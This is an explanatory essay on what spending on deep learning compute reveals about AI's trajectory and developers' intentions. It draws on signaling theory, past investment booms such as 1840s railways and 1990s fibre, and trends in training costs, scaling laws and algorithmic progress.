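# What spending on deep learning shows about where AI is going and what its developers intend

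## What a spending figure measures, and what it can reveal about beliefs and intentions

Deep learning is the technique behind nearly all current AI systems. A program adjusts the numerical settings, often many billions, of a large artificial neural network until the network does well on its training examples. Deep learning takes a lot of compute, the computing power that developers use to train, test and run models. Companies and governments now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on compute. Amazon alone has budgeted $220 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*.

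Some people take spending on deep learning as evidence that transformative AI is coming, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Others conclude only that the people paying sincerely expect it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), say they care about safety, and critics answer that their budgets look like those of any firm chasing revenue. All of these arguments depend on what a spending figure counts and on how likely the same spending would have been if the conclusion were false.

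### What the figures count

Press reports put at least five different quantities under the heading of AI spending.

| Figure | What it counts | Where the same money turns up again |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | Money a firm spends on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips; its accounts record the sum at purchase and charge it as a cost over the asset's life | The chip maker's sales; the rent that users of the data centre pay |
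| Yearly compute bill | What a developer pays in one year for computing power | The cloud company's revenue |
| Venture funding | What investors pay for shares in a private company | Whatever the company then buys, often compute |
| Purchase commitment | A signed promise to buy compute or equipment later, which may or may not be cancellable | The seller's order book now; the buyer's capital expenditure or compute bill later |
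| Announced plan | A sum that a firm says it intends to spend, with or without contracts | The commitments it signs to carry out the plan |

It is usually safe to add figures of the same kind, for the same year, from different firms. Amazon's capital expenditure can be added to Microsoft's because each buys its own buildings and chips. Adding figures of different kinds can count the same money more than once. Suppose investors put $1 billion into a developer, the developer spends it on renting compute, and the cloud company spends the same amount on the chips it rents out. Venture funding, the compute bill and capital expenditure are each $1 billion, so adding them gives $3 billion when only $1 billion worth of chips was bought. Sometimes the investor is the chip maker, which funds a customer that then buys its chips, as mts.kg describes in its summary of a study of AI finance. Marciniak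 (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, warns that even comparing venture capital with corporate capital expenditure or public research money can make AI investment look more exceptional than it is.

Purchase commitments are the hardest spending figures to interpret, because they are large, cover many years, and stay off the buyer's balance sheet until the supplier delivers. Sean (2026) points out in *Purchase Commitments, Explained* that Alphabet, Meta and Amazon counted them differently in their filings for 30 September 2026. The Next Web's July 2026 total of nearly $2.4 trillion includes chip orders, power contracts and data-centre leases of up to 30 years. The article gives commitments of about $900 billion for Alphabet and $700 billion for Meta, but for Amazon it gives a single year's capital budget of $220 billion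 instead of total commitments. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports almost $350 billion of non-cancellable commitments for Meta at the end of June, about half of The Next Web's figure. The difference is probably the leases, which make up about half of the larger figure.

Spending under these contracts can also be years away. Sellers report the contracts as backlog, meaning signed orders they have yet to fulfil. According to a February article in Advisor Perspectives (2026), Oracle expected to deliver only 10 percent of its backlog within twelve months and another 30 percent in the two years after that, leaving 60 percent more than three years away. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) puts the large technology firms' commitments at $3 trillion, but adds that the period is unclear and that the firms could in theory renegotiate.

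Anthropic's amended stock prospectus shows how the same money can be counted twice. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company's contracts require it to pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, even if it never uses the capacity. The same $276.2 billion is included in the three sellers' backlogs, and the payments will help to cover data centres that the sellers book as capital expenditure. Adding Anthropic's commitments to the clouds' capital spending therefore counts part of those data centres twice. Meta's commitments present the same problem because they are mostly for cloud capacity from other companies. Axios explains that those companies can borrow against a creditworthy buyer's promise and build before the buyer has paid anything, so the promise, the loan and the construction may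 each be counted in someone's estimate of AI investment.

Loose labels make this worse. *AI*, a newsletter post (Parekh, 2026), refers to Anthropic's "compute bill" in connection with $517 billion of deals, but that sum covers contracts over several years, so a single year's bill would be far smaller. Totals can also mix contracts with estimates. The investor and blogger Tunguz puts OpenAI's commitments for 2025 to 2035 at $1.15 trillion, but $350 billion of that is an estimate for a deal with the chip designer Broadcom, because the deal's financial terms are not public.

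### Three conclusions from one payment

People use spending figures to support conclusions about the technology (AI will transform the economy), the spender's beliefs (the firm expects it to), or the spender's motives. Even if the figure is accurate, each conclusion needs a different argument. The conclusion about technology requires either that the spender forecasts well or that the spending itself produces enough progress to make the forecast come true. The conclusion about beliefs requires ruling out other reasons for the spending. Among motives, commercial intent means acting for revenue, market position or share price, while safety-relevant intent means being willing to give up money, speed or market position to reduce harm from AI. A firm may sincerely expect AI to transform the economy and be wrong, or it may be right and want the transformation only for the revenue.

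Revealed preference means inferring what someone believes or wants from what they choose to do. The economist Paul Samuelson began this approach in 1938, hoping to rid economics of unobservable "utility". Later work showed how to construct a utility function, a numerical ranking of what a person wants, from a finite record of choices. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) recounts this history and the standard objection to identifying preferences with choices, which is that a choice reveals a preference only to an observer who knows what the chooser believed. In one of its examples, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, mistaking it for avocado cream. An observer who infers that Sam likes wasabi will predict Sam's later choices badly. Models of consumer choice usually avoid this problem by assuming that all the buyer's beliefs are correct. That assumption may be adequate for grocery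 purchases, but not for AI investment, where the investors' beliefs are in question.

Suppose a firm will build a $100 billion data centre whenever the probability of success multiplied by the payoff exceeds the cost. A firm certain of a $110 billion payoff from ordinary cloud customers would build it. So would a firm that sees an 11 percent chance of a $1 trillion payoff from transformative AI and expects nothing otherwise, because its expected payoff is also $110 billion. An observer could infer from the purchase that probability times payoff exceeded $100 billion, but could infer very little about either number separately.

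### Talk, and signals that cost something

One could ask a firm what it believes and intends, and its answer can be informative even if it would face no penalty for a false one. Economists call such statements cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows more than a receiver and sends a message, after which the receiver takes an action that affects both. In equilibrium the sender reports only the range in which the truth lies, and the report becomes more informative as the two sides' interests move closer together. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, talk can reveal everything if the interests coincide, but nothing useful if one side's gain is the other's loss.

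In a simple version of the model, the truth is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the speaker wants the listener's estimate to be 0.1 too high. The listener can't trust a precise report because the speaker would exaggerate it. At best, the speaker can choose between two vague reports, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". If the speaker wants the estimate to be at least 0.25 too high, no report is informative. An AI executive's interests partly match those of investors. Both lose if the company builds for demand that never arrives, but the executive also gains from a higher share price today. The claim that "AI will be very big" may therefore give investors some information, though an exact growth rate gives them little. Statements about ethics have a similar limit. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that a developer's declaration of good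 intent is a signal only if the developers who make such declarations reliably act on them.

A costly signal is an action that informs observers because an insincere actor would find it too expensive to take. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the classic model, in which employers can observe education but not ability. Low-ability workers produce 1 and high-ability workers produce 2. An amount *y* of education costs a low-ability worker *y* and a high-ability worker *y*/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold *y\** and 1 to everyone else. Low-ability workers skip education if 1 > 2 − *y\**, and high-ability workers get it if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, so any threshold between 1 and 2 separates the groups perfectly, even though education adds nothing to output in the model. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and employers would learn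 nothing from it.

The main weakness of capital expenditure as a signal of belief in transformative AI is that a company without that belief loses nothing by building a data centre that pays for itself in ordinary cloud rentals. Spence noted that a signal can be informative about one trait but not about another, because its cost may vary with only one of them.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) applied the idea to international relations and distinguished tying hands (creating a penalty for backing down later) from sinking costs (incurring a cost now). In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) observed that these differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what happens afterwards. Combining these distinctions gives four kinds of signal. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied them to AI in *Decoding Intentions*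 (2023), which includes a case study of how private companies, among them Anthropic and OpenAI, signal through the release of language models.

- Tying hands: the sender makes a public commitment and pays only if it backs out. A developer that promises to test its models before release loses face if it skips the tests.
- Sunk costs: the sender pays at the outset and cannot get the money back, as when a government builds a large facility for testing AI systems.
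- Installment costs: the sender takes on payments that fall due later, such as the continuing expense of accounting for how a data centre uses its AI chips.
- Reducible costs: the sender pays up front but can offset the expense later by its own conduct. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters, which make a war less costly if it goes on to fight one.

Commercial spending fits this scheme fairly well. A finished data centre is partly a sunk cost, and a contract like Anthropic's, under which the company must pay whether or not it uses the capacity, is an installment cost. Quek distinguishes installments that the sender must pay from those it may never pay in full, so a purchase commitment deserves less weight if the buyer can cancel or renegotiate it.

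Quek also ran survey experiments with 1,707 American adults to test how people respond. Each participant read about a country that had threatened war and attached a cost of 0, 2 or 10 to the threat, where 10 meant extremely costly. Sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made the threat more believable only at 10, while reducible costs did so even at 2. The experiments don't settle what ought to persuade people, but they suggest why very large budgets impress observers.

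### Why reassurance is harder to signal than resolve

A government that truly means to fight can stake its reputation on fighting without losing anything, since it will never have to back down. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, finds that the prominent ways of signalling peaceful intentions, by contrast, require a sacrifice even from sincere states. A state that cuts its forces to reassure one neighbour becomes more exposed to others, however benign it is. Honest states therefore hesitate to send strong signals, and hostile states can copy the weak ones. Rising powers have a particular reason to fake cooperation, because opposition now could keep them from becoming as strong as they expect to be.

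*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the four kinds of signal to a United States that might gain overwhelming power from AI and wants to assure rivals that it would not abuse it. Sunk costs are a weak signal here because an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from keeping its rivals calm, so it would accept the same costs and bide its time. A state's intentions may also change as its power grows, which would make even an honest signal out of date.

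Unlike great powers, companies face laws and customers. Still, a developer that claims to put safety before speed is offering reassurance, and delaying a product may put it behind its rivals whether or not it is sincere. Safety measures that require little sacrifice are therefore weak evidence that a developer intends to prioritize safety, and the lack of a large sacrifice is weaker evidence of bad faith than it first appears. Motives are also hard to tell apart from outside, since a delay may come from caution or from a shortage of chips. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments.

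### An illustrative calculation

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favors one hypothesis over a rival. It is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

Suppose an observer starts with a 20 percent probability that a firm expects transformative AI, and an 80 percent probability that it only expects good cloud sales. The firm then spends heavily. A firm that expects transformative AI would do so with probability 0.95, and a firm that expects good cloud sales with probability 0.8. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.8, or about 1.19, and the updated probability is

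(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.80) = 0.19 / 0.83 ≈ 23 percent.

Heavy spending therefore raises the observer's probability that the firm believes in transformative AI by only three percentage points. Under the same assumptions, a lack of heavy spending would have changed it much more, cutting it to about 6 percent. Even if nearly all firms that believe in transformative AI spend heavily, heavy spending may do little to identify them.

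Now suppose the firm takes a further step, say signing non-cancellable contracts far larger than revenue from ordinary cloud demand could pay for, and that believers do this with probability 0.5 and the others with probability 0.05. The ratio is 10, and the probability that the firm is a believer rises from 20 percent to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.04), about 71 percent. This step is much better evidence than the budget, even though half of the believers would not take it.

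Five years of heavy spending would raise the probability from 20 to about 37 percent if each year were an independent piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.19. The actual increase is smaller because a firm that expects good cloud sales one year will probably expect them the next, so the later budgets add little to the first.

The 71 percent is also a probability about what the firm expects. How likely the firm is to be right depends on its record as a forecaster and on what the money buys. Testing the firm's motive requires a different pair of hypotheses, such as that it would give up revenue to reduce harm and that it would not. Heavy spending on data centres may be about equally likely under both.

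## Earlier investment booms whose outcomes are known

Past booms give a partial record of how often heavy spenders have been right about a technology. The two kinds closest to deep learning are government and corporate spending on AI in the 1980s and the private building of two large networks, Britain's railways in the 1840s and America's long-distance optical fibre in the late 1990s.

### Artificial intelligence in the 1980s

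Most AI researchers of the 1980s wrote knowledge down as explicit rules and had a program draw conclusions from them, rather than training neural networks. The main commercial product was the expert system, which held a specialist's knowledge of one narrow field as hundreds of "if-then" rules.

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build a computer that would reason by logic, with many processors working in parallel. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or $417 million, and the staff at about 100 young engineers. They built five models, one of them with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum. *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) credits the engineers with showing that logic could serve as a single framework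 for designing hardware and software together, and that parallel processing brought enormous gains.

Critics called Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project a failure because no commercial results followed. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that the ministry funding it meant to support basic research, not to make Japanese industry more competitive. Funding ended after the planned ten years and a short extension. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Fifth Generation Computer*, the project's yearly cost was under 1 percent of the Japanese electronics industry's research spending, and the ministry stopped funding large computer research projects afterwards.

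Many foreigners took the budget for a forecast that logic machines would dominate the market, though if Nakamura and Shibuya are right, it was never one. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor and the leading promoter of expert systems, persuaded Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing unless Washington spent heavily too. Britain and the European Community soon started similar programs. Because the governments were partly reacting to one another, their budgets were not independent judgments that the research would succeed.

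The American answer was the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent an extra $1.0 billion on it between 1983 and 1993 (Roland and Shiman 2002, *Strategic Computing*). The goal was to build computers that would see, hear, speak and think like a person. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to improve chips, computer designs and AI software together and find out what they made possible. His superior, Robert Cooper, thought that Congress and the armed forces would pay only for products. The plan DARPA sold therefore promised a self-driving land vehicle, an automated assistant for pilots and a system for managing battles.

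Roland and Shiman conclude that agencies in this position "promise what they must". Their account also suggests that the budget is weak evidence of DARPA's confidence, since the agency takes high risks for high gains and may fail on 85 percent of its attempts.

The results were uneven. Work on speech recognition and natural language met or exceeded the goals set in 1983. The navy got two expert systems that it used for planning, and some people say that a logistics program called DART, used in the 1991 Gulf War, justified all of the initiative's AI spending. But computer vision remained too unreliable for the vehicle, and researchers could not combine the abilities of separate expert systems into one general-purpose reasoner. DARPA gave up the vehicle at the end of 1987 and also cancelled the pilot's assistant. Budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 had already reduced the initiative's funding, and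 the managers who remained turned to building faster computers for scientific problems. Roland and Shiman write that almost no one noticed when the initiative ended on 30 June 1993.

Private investors also spent heavily, about $1 billion in 1985 alone according to estimates cited in *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026). They had some evidence that expert systems could save money. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, used one called XCON to work out which parts each order required, and said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. But XCON's rules, which initially numbered 480, needed constant upkeep. By 1989 the company had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, according to *Communications of the ACM*, and few other companies could afford that.

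Senator also writes that expert systems gave unreliable answers at the limits of their knowledge, could not learn, and often automated only a small part of a job. For example, a program that diagnosed disease saved doctors little time because diagnosis takes up little of their day. Several start-ups sold "shells", programs without any rules, although writing the rules was the expensive part. Others sold computers designed for AI software, which lost out to cheaper general-purpose workstations. None of the four leading expert-system companies that Senator names still exists, though database makers adopted some of their methods.

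The relational database, which stores information in linked tables, had a very similar start. According to Communications of the ACM, it too began as a bold idea whose practicality was disputed, went through impressive prototypes, and reached the market through start-ups with close ties to universities. It became the standard way to store corporate data and made Oracle one of the world's most successful companies. Early investment would have been a poor way to predict the two technologies' different outcomes.

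The money also did not go to neural networks, the kind of AI that eventually worked best. The major textbooks of the time ignored them or dismissed them in a sentence or two, and the researchers who still worked on them used names such as machine learning and pattern recognition. Someone who concluded from the budgets of 1985 that AI would be important was right, but about three decades early, and the AI that became important relied mostly on a technique those budgets did not fund.

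### British railways in the 1840s

The railway boom was far larger relative to the economy. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) estimates that Britain put 7.3 percent of its GDP into railways in 1847, the peak year. *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (Campbell and Turner, 2015) gives 5.7 percent for 1846, 6.7 percent for 1847 and 4.7 percent for 1848. Odlyzko's yearly figures for 1845 to 1850 add up to £158 million, more than a quarter of one year's GDP. Nearly all of the money came from private individuals.

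Most earlier investment booms ended badly. Odlyzko's index of railway shares fell from 167.9 in July 1845 to 60.5 in October 1849, a drop of 64 percent. Dividends fell from 7.0 percent of the shares' face value in 1847 to 2.7 percent by the end of 1850, according to Campbell and Turner.

Investors had hoped for returns of about 10 percent, although the companies officially projected only about 7 percent for the new lines. Odlyzko finds that construction then cost about 50 percent more than planned, running costs took 50 percent of revenue instead of 40, and revenue was 30 to 40 percent below forecast. For example, a line that was expected to cost £100 and return 7 percent needed revenue of £11.67 a year, of which running costs would take £4.67 and leave £7. If the line cost £150 instead and revenue was 35 percent lower, at £7.58, running costs would take half of that and leave £3.79, a return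 of 2.5 percent. Any one of these errors alone would have left the return above 4 percent, but together they pushed it below the roughly 3 percent that government bonds paid.

Investors were much more accurate about the eventual size of the railway system. Odlyzko calculates that they were implicitly counting on revenue of £60 million a year by about 1850, ten times that of 1845. Revenue was only £15 million in 1852, but it had reached £109 million, or 6 percent of GDP, by 1905. Investors also expected more than 20,000 miles of track within about six years. Britain had about 7,300 miles in 1852 and about 24,000 at the peak in the early 1920s.

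Historians disagree about how foolish these investors were. Odlyzko describes a collective hallucination, because investors could have used public information and simple arithmetic to see by mid-1846 that returns would disappoint. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, finds that investors priced shares sensibly given their expectations, and predicted dividends well in the short term but not further ahead. On either account, their willingness to pay was a poor guide to returns several years later.

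Competition also drove the railway companies to build. Campbell and Turner compare their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all might have been better off if none had expanded, but each stood to lose by holding back while its rivals built. In 1843 the London and South Western Railway had the only route from London to Southampton. By 1850 a passenger could travel the first 56 miles with the Great Western and use the older company only for the last 32. The companies most exposed to such competition expanded the most, although the sample is small. A company might even seek permission for a branch line that was sure to lose money, because it would lose more if a rival owned the line, and such spending reflected the threat from the rival more than the line's prospects.

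The companies also kept investing after confidence had gone. In 1850, with share prices near their lowest, they invested £13 million, more than in any year before 1845. They had already spent so much that finishing a line for a small return seemed better than abandoning it.

Britain also had a railway boom in the 1830s, about half the size of the one in the 1840s. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) shows that the earlier boom was wildly speculative but still made money for investors. Forecasters estimated each line's revenue from existing road and canal traffic, and their estimates proved very good. That success encouraged the boom of the 1840s, in which the same method failed. *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) quotes Odlyzko calling a third boom, in the 1860s, "a disaster for investors". Investors did well only in the first of the three booms, though the technology was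 much the same in all of them.

### Optical fibre in the late 1990s

Odlyzko estimates that telephone and internet carriers spent around $100 billion on long-distance fibre in the United States. American GDP was then about $10 trillion a year, so the total, spread over several years, was roughly 1 percent of one year's output.

From the end of 1997 to the end of 2001, carriers increased the length of fibre in the ground about fivefold, while better equipment let each fibre carry about a hundred times as much. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold. Planners had assumed that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months, but it was doubling about once a year. They had also applied the internet's growth rate to the whole network, although the internet used only about a tenth of the network's bandwidth in 1997.

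*Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* (Deseret News, June 2001) reports that the price of a ten-year contract for a line carrying nearly 600 conversations had fallen from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million. Carriers said the glut was temporary. *OSA Centennial Snapshots* (Optics & Photonics News) puts shareholders' losses in the trillion-dollar range, many times what the fibre had cost, because most of what they lost was the inflated market value of their shares.

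It is less clear what became of the fibre. TechFinitive's *The infrastructure nobody wanted is the infrastructure everyone uses* says the surplus later carried Netflix, Zoom and corporate cloud traffic. In 2023 Odlyzko had the impression that carriers never lit much of it, because better fibre came on the market and some carriers threaded it through empty ducts left over from the boom. Magorian (2023), a network engineer answering him in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, thought the vast majority should still be usable. Both may be right, since usable fibre can lie unused. The internet became indispensable in any case, but it may not have needed all the cable laid for it.

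### Sincerity, importance and profit

For the two government projects, the last column of the table asks whether the funder got what it paid for.

| Case | Were the spenders sincere? | Was the technology important? | Did the investors profit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | Probably, about the research | Parallel computing, yes; logic machines, no | The research, yes; no commercial return |
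| Strategic Computing | About the research, yes; the promised products were partly a sales pitch | Several parts, yes | Some useful systems, but no machine intelligence |
| Expert systems | Mostly | Modestly, as a feature of other software | Mostly no |
| Railways, 1830s | Mostly | Yes | Yes, if they held on |
| Railways, 1840s | Shareholders mostly; companies often built to keep out rivals | Yes | Mostly no |
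| Optical fibre | Mostly | Yes | Mostly no |

The answers in one column do not determine those in the next. People who sincerely believed in expert systems invested in a technology that turned out to be of modest importance. A railway company that built a branch line only to keep out a rival still left a town with a railway. The shareholders of the 1840s lost money even though they were right about railways.

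Competition explains much of the gap between importance and profit, since rivals copy a good idea and customers get most of the benefit through lower prices. Harford cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that between 1948 and 2001, innovating companies in the United States kept 3.7 percent of the value of their innovations. That is an average over many industries, and some innovators kept far more. AI could likewise be very valuable to society but a bad investment for the companies building it, so heavy losses at those companies would be weak evidence that AI had failed as a technology.

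### How far the comparison with AI holds

Odlyzko himself is unimpressed by analogies between railways and AI. He told Harford that people at least understood how railways worked and what they were for. IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025), which compares large technology firms with the fibre builders, put the firms' planned spending on AI data centres at $364 billion to $400 billion. That was a little over 1 percent of American GDP. Budgets have grown since, but railway spending in 1847 was several times larger as a share of GDP.

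A bigger difference is that AI chips lose their value much faster than track or fibre. If demand arrived ten years later than the builders expected, a railway embankment that lasts a century would have ninety years of use left, but chips with a working life of five years would be worthless. Only the buildings and power connections would remain for later users, as the empty ducts did after the fibre boom. Investing too early would therefore cost AI investors more than it cost the railways' backers, even if they were right about the demand. The chips' short life also makes the spending somewhat more informative about timing, because a firm that buys chips because of a forecast must expect them to pay for themselves within a few years, though firms that buy them to keep up with rivals may have no such expectation.

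Much current AI spending also serves existing customers, whereas most of the fibre lay idle. Senator cites a finding that 78 percent of organizations use AI for at least one function, but also one that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilot projects are failing. Existing demand offers only limited protection, because earlier booms had it too. Some railways were paying dividends of 10 percent before the boom of the 1840s, XCON was saving its owner millions, and internet traffic really was doubling every year. The railway and fibre builders went wrong by expecting demand to grow several times faster than it did. Data centres are busy today, which shows that past investment found customers but not whether demand will grow as fast as the capacity now under construction.

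The choice of cases is also biased. People remember the railway boom of the 1840s and the fibre boom because so many investors lost so much, and seldom mention the railway investment of the 1830s, when patient investors did well. A list of famous crashes will therefore exaggerate how often heavy investment ends in losses. It will probably also exaggerate how often the technology turns out to be important, since the railways and the internet are famous partly because so many people came to use them. Promoters in the 1830s also sought money for trains driven by sails and by rockets, and hardly anyone now counts those among the technologies that investors got wrong. Forecasters can also underestimate a technology. In the early 1980s the consulting firm McKinsey predicted 800,000 American mobile phone subscribers by 2000, and there were more than 100 million.

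## How much progress the money buys: frontier training runs since 2016

Investors in earlier booms often misjudged demand. Spending on AI could still help make the forecasts behind it come true, if more money reliably produces more capable models. That link is easiest to measure in frontier training runs, the long computations in which developers train their most capable models.

### Training costs and training compute

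Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimate that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs has grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90 percent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Over eight years, that is a factor of about 1,100, with a range of about 260 to 5,000. Their estimates include energy, staff and the share of the chips' useful life that each run uses up, rather than the chips' full purchase price. For models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars, while energy was only 2 to 6 percent of the total. If the trend continues, the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, report a slightly faster rate, equivalent to 2.8 times a year.

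Compute has grown faster than cost, partly because chips have become cheaper to use. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with an interval of fourfold to sixfold. Its *Trends in AI* still gave that rate in November 2026.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in developers' total compute bills at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Those bills include the cost of serving customers, so the cost of individual training runs may not have risen at the same rate.

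### The final run within a developer's budget

The run that produces a released model is the last step of a research program. Developers first train many smaller models to compare methods, and some large runs fail or never lead to a product. After release, they also pay to run the model for users (inference). Epoch AI has worked out how three developers divided their spending.

| Developer and period | Total expenses | Research and training compute | Inference compute | Staff and everything else |
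|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7 billion | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| Minimax (China), January to September 2025 | $314 million | 45% | 12% | 43% |
| Z.ai (China), January to June 2025 | $312 million | 59% | 3% | 38% |

The Chinese figures come from documents the two companies published when they went public in January 2026. Anthropic's come from press reports of its year-end projections, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative.

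None of the three breakdowns separates final runs from other research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list how research budgets are divided as one of the biggest unknowns in the field, though they note that developers often use a large part of their compute for experiments. Anthropic has started to share some information in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes compute allocation as one of its three measures.

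A rough calculation suggests that the final training run can be a small part of a developer's compute spending. Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train (Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a price of one dollar for 10^17 operations, taken from a 2021 source, and assumes that a dollar buys 1.4 times as many each year. After five years a dollar would buy about 5.4 × 10^17 operations, so 10^26 would cost about $190 million, or about 2 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. The true price could easily be double or half that, and Anthropic trains several models a year, but final runs would still be a small part of its compute spending.

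An outsider who sees a compute bill double can't conclude that the next model will be trained with twice as much compute. The extra money may have gone to serving more customers or running more experiments.

### Scaling laws

The main evidence that more compute makes models more capable comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, when a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the usual measure of these predictions with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and checks what probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the tokens in the test. A model that always gave the correct token a 50 percent chance would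 have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor's loss would be zero.

No model can reach zero on real text, because people's next words are partly unpredictable. A scaling law relates the loss *L* to the training compute *C*:

L(C) = A × C^(−α) + L₀

Here *L₀* is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and the other term is the reducible loss. The exponent α determines how fast the reducible loss falls. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and several colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University estimated α at about 0.05. At that value, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 11 percent, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving it would take about a million times the compute.

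DeepMind researchers replaced that estimate with the "Chinchilla" laws in 2022, after finding that developers had been training models that were too large for the amount of text used. Gundlach and colleagues use a later fit of this kind, with an exponent of 0.155 and a floor of 1.7. With these values, ten times the compute cuts the loss above that floor by 30 percent, and halving it takes about 87 times the compute. Developers got more progress from each extra dollar by using the same chips better.

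Returns still diminish. According to the same formula, the reducible loss is 0.20 at 10^24 operations, 0.14 at 10^25 and 0.10 at 10^26. The second tenfold increase costs ten times as much as the first but reduces the loss by less.

Lower loss also has no fixed value to a user. Gundlach and colleagues plotted scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against loss and found an S-shaped curve, with scores improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then very little near the top. The same reduction in loss could therefore greatly improve a model's performance on one task and make no visible difference on another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

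### Dividing progress among money, chips and algorithms

Developers can increase a model's effective compute by spending more, by buying chips that provide more compute per dollar, or by improving algorithmic efficiency, so that they need less compute to reach a given level of performance. These gains multiply. If, each year, spending on training grows by a factor of 3.5, compute per dollar by 1.4 and algorithmic efficiency by 6, effective compute grows by a factor of 3.5 × 1.4 × 6 ≈ 29.

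Logarithms turn this product into a sum, which makes it possible to give each source a share. The natural logarithm of 3.5 is 1.25 and that of 29 is 3.38, so spending supplies about 37 percent of the growth. Hardware supplies 10 percent and algorithms 53 percent. The result depends heavily on the inputs:

| Assumption | Spending | Hardware | Algorithms | Yearly gain | Spending's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
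| Starting example | 3.5 | 1.4 | 6 | 29 | 37% |
| Cottier and colleagues' cost growth | 2.4 | 1.4 | 6 | 20 | 29% |
| Older estimate for algorithms | 3.5 | 1.4 | 3 | 15 | 47% |
| Slowest plausible algorithms | 3.5 | 1.4 | 2 | 10 | 55% |

The 3.5 is the least direct of these numbers. Gundlach and colleagues got 3.57 by dividing fivefold yearly growth in training compute between 2010 and 2022 by 1.4 for better hardware, not by adding up actual spending. The costs that Cottier and colleagues estimated from 2016 onwards grew more slowly. There is less disagreement about hardware improvement, for which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives 1.3 times a year instead of 1.4.

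The sixfold figure for algorithms comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which puts many tests on one numerical scale to compare models that never took the same test. It describes its estimates as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. An earlier study led by Anson Ho, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found that algorithms doubled effective compute about every eight months, or nearly threefold a year. It notes that the doubling often takes one to two years in other areas of computing. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2 (2019) fell 700-fold by 2026, which works out at 2.5 times a year. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year.

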